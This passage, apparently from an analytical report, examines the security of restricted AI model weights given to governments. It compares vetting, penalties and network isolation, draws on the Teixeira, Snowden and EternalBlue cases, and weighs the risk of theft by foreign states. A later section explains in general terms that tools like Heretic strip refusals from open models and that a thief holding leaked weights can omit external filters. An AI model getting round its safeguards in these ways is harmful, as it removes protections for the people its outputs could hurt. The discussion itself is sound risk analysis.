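Governments already do that kind of vetting. The comparison below uses American practice for people with access to classified systems. It applies only when an agency receives a copy of the weights, since a hosted model's weights never reach the agency.

| | Meta's list in 2023 | A US government list | Likely effect on risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background checks | Affiliation, research purpose and email address | Investigation of finances, criminal record and foreign ties | Fewer casual leaks, some protection from spies |
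| Penalties | Loss of the licence | Dismissal and possibly prison | Fewer casual leaks |
| Network | Whatever the recipient used | Often isolated from the internet | Much harder to leak, harder to steal |
| Logging | None that Meta could see | By the institution, often out of the developer's sight | Helps if somebody reads the logs |
| People who can copy the weights | Up to 4,000 researchers and their colleagues | Not public, perhaps a few administrators per site | Lower if it is really a few |
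| Contractors | Not addressed | Common | Higher |
| Motives | Enthusiasm, mockery, wanting to share | Grievance, money, ideology, showing off | Fewer hobbyists, more targets for recruitment |
| Value to a foreign state | Low, since LLaMA trailed the best models | High for a frontier or military model | More attempts at theft |

Whether someone could go to prison under the US Espionage Act for leaking a restricted government model depends on whether the model counts as defence information. The Act allows up to ten years for each count of leaking such information. A commercial model doesn't qualify just because an agency runs it, but one fine-tuned on classified files more plausibly would. Stealing a company's trade secrets is a separate crime that carries up to ten years in prison, or 15 if the thief means to benefit a foreign government. Either charge would frighten a recipient more than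 Meta's licence did in 2023.

Clearances and penalties don't stop every casual leak. Jack Teixeira, a young airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top secret clearance and posted classified documents to friends in a gaming group on Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, a month after the LLaMA leak, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He apparently wanted to impress people online, which the government's vetting had missed. One might guess that llamanon had a similar motive.

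But Teixeira leaked text, which he could retype or photograph. Weights are too large to copy that way. Even the smallest LLaMA, quantized to 4 bits, would fill more than a million printed pages. Anyone taking a model off an isolated network has to connect a storage device or remove a disk, and a well-run site controls both. The isolated network is probably the biggest advantage a government access list has over Meta's. It would have prevented anyone from sharing LLaMA through a forwarded link or a torrent, but only if the institution never kept a copy on an ordinary server.

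It works least well against administrators, whose job includes moving files. Edward Snowden was a systems administrator for a contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, when he took documents from the National Security Agency. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists Booz Allen among 14 companies through which Meta offered Llama for US national security work. Llama's weights are public, but the same companies could well handle models with restricted weights. A contractor, Triad National Security, also runs Los Alamos for the Department of Energy. Contractors go through the same clearance process as government staff, so they needn't be less trustworthy, but they add employers, offices and computer systems that the developer may never have heard of.

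Theft by a foreign state is the larger worry. No intelligence service needed to steal LLaMA, since it could have applied under a university's name or waited a week for the torrent. A frontier model with military fine-tuning is worth a serious operation, and an intelligence service could use a list of the institutions that hold it to choose targets. A state would not post the stolen weights publicly, as the LLaMA leaker did on 4chan, so the developer might not learn of the theft for years. Isolation and vetting make theft harder, but the model's value also attracts more capable thieves. It is hard to say whether the overall risk rises or falls without knowing how many copies exist and how each site guards its own.

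The answer may be reassuring for o3. The public could already use it through ChatGPT when the briefcases arrived, and newer models have since overtaken it. A state that stole it in 2026 would gain less than one that had stolen it on the day of delivery. A state would gain much more by stealing a government copy of a current frontier model.

### Why relaxed refusals make a leaked copy harder to remedy

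A developer may find that a restricted variant will help with something it shouldn't, such as writing malware for a user who claims to be testing a hospital's network. If the developer hosts the model, it can replace the model for everyone or put a filter in front of it that night, but it can't do either to a copy on someone else's disk.

Even an approved copy on a disconnected network is slow to correct, because the developer has to deliver a new version and the institution has to install it. If a copy leaks, the developer has nobody to send the new version to, and whoever holds the copy would have no reason to accept a less helpful model.

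A leaked restricted variant is also more useful to a criminal on the first day than a leaked public model, because the developer has already removed some of the refusals. For a small model this saves the thief only minutes, since Heretic and similar programs strip refusals from open models quickly. It matters more for a model that takes up terabytes, because retraining it needs a large amount of expensive hardware, and a thief who could barely afford to run it might be unable to alter it. Filters that run beside a hosted model give no protection after either kind of theft, because they are separate programs that a thief with the weights can leave out.

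The harm a leak could do also depends on which refusals the developer has relaxed. A model that will attack computer networks could do a lot of damage, whereas one that will summarise documents marked secret gives little new help to someone who has no such documents. Anthropic says Claude Gov refuses less when handling classified material and mentions no other relaxation, while Daybreak's looser safeguards concern cyber work. On the public evidence, then, the relaxation that would be most dangerous in a leaked copy is the one for cyber work, and the developer of that model has kept the weights.

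Fine-tuning on secret data creates a separate risk, because language models memorise some of their training text and anyone with the weights can query them indefinitely to extract it. If a model trained on French defence data leaked, it could therefore expose some of that data, and replacing the model with a better version would not make the data secret again.

Defenders couldn't recall a leaked model, so they would have to protect its targets. They faced the same problem in April 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the National Security Agency had reportedly developed and that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations still hadn't installed it in May, when criminals used EternalBlue in the WannaCry attack. According to RAND, the attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.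 Installing the patch was enough to stop EternalBlue because the tool depended on a single flaw, but a capable cyber model could keep looking for new flaws.
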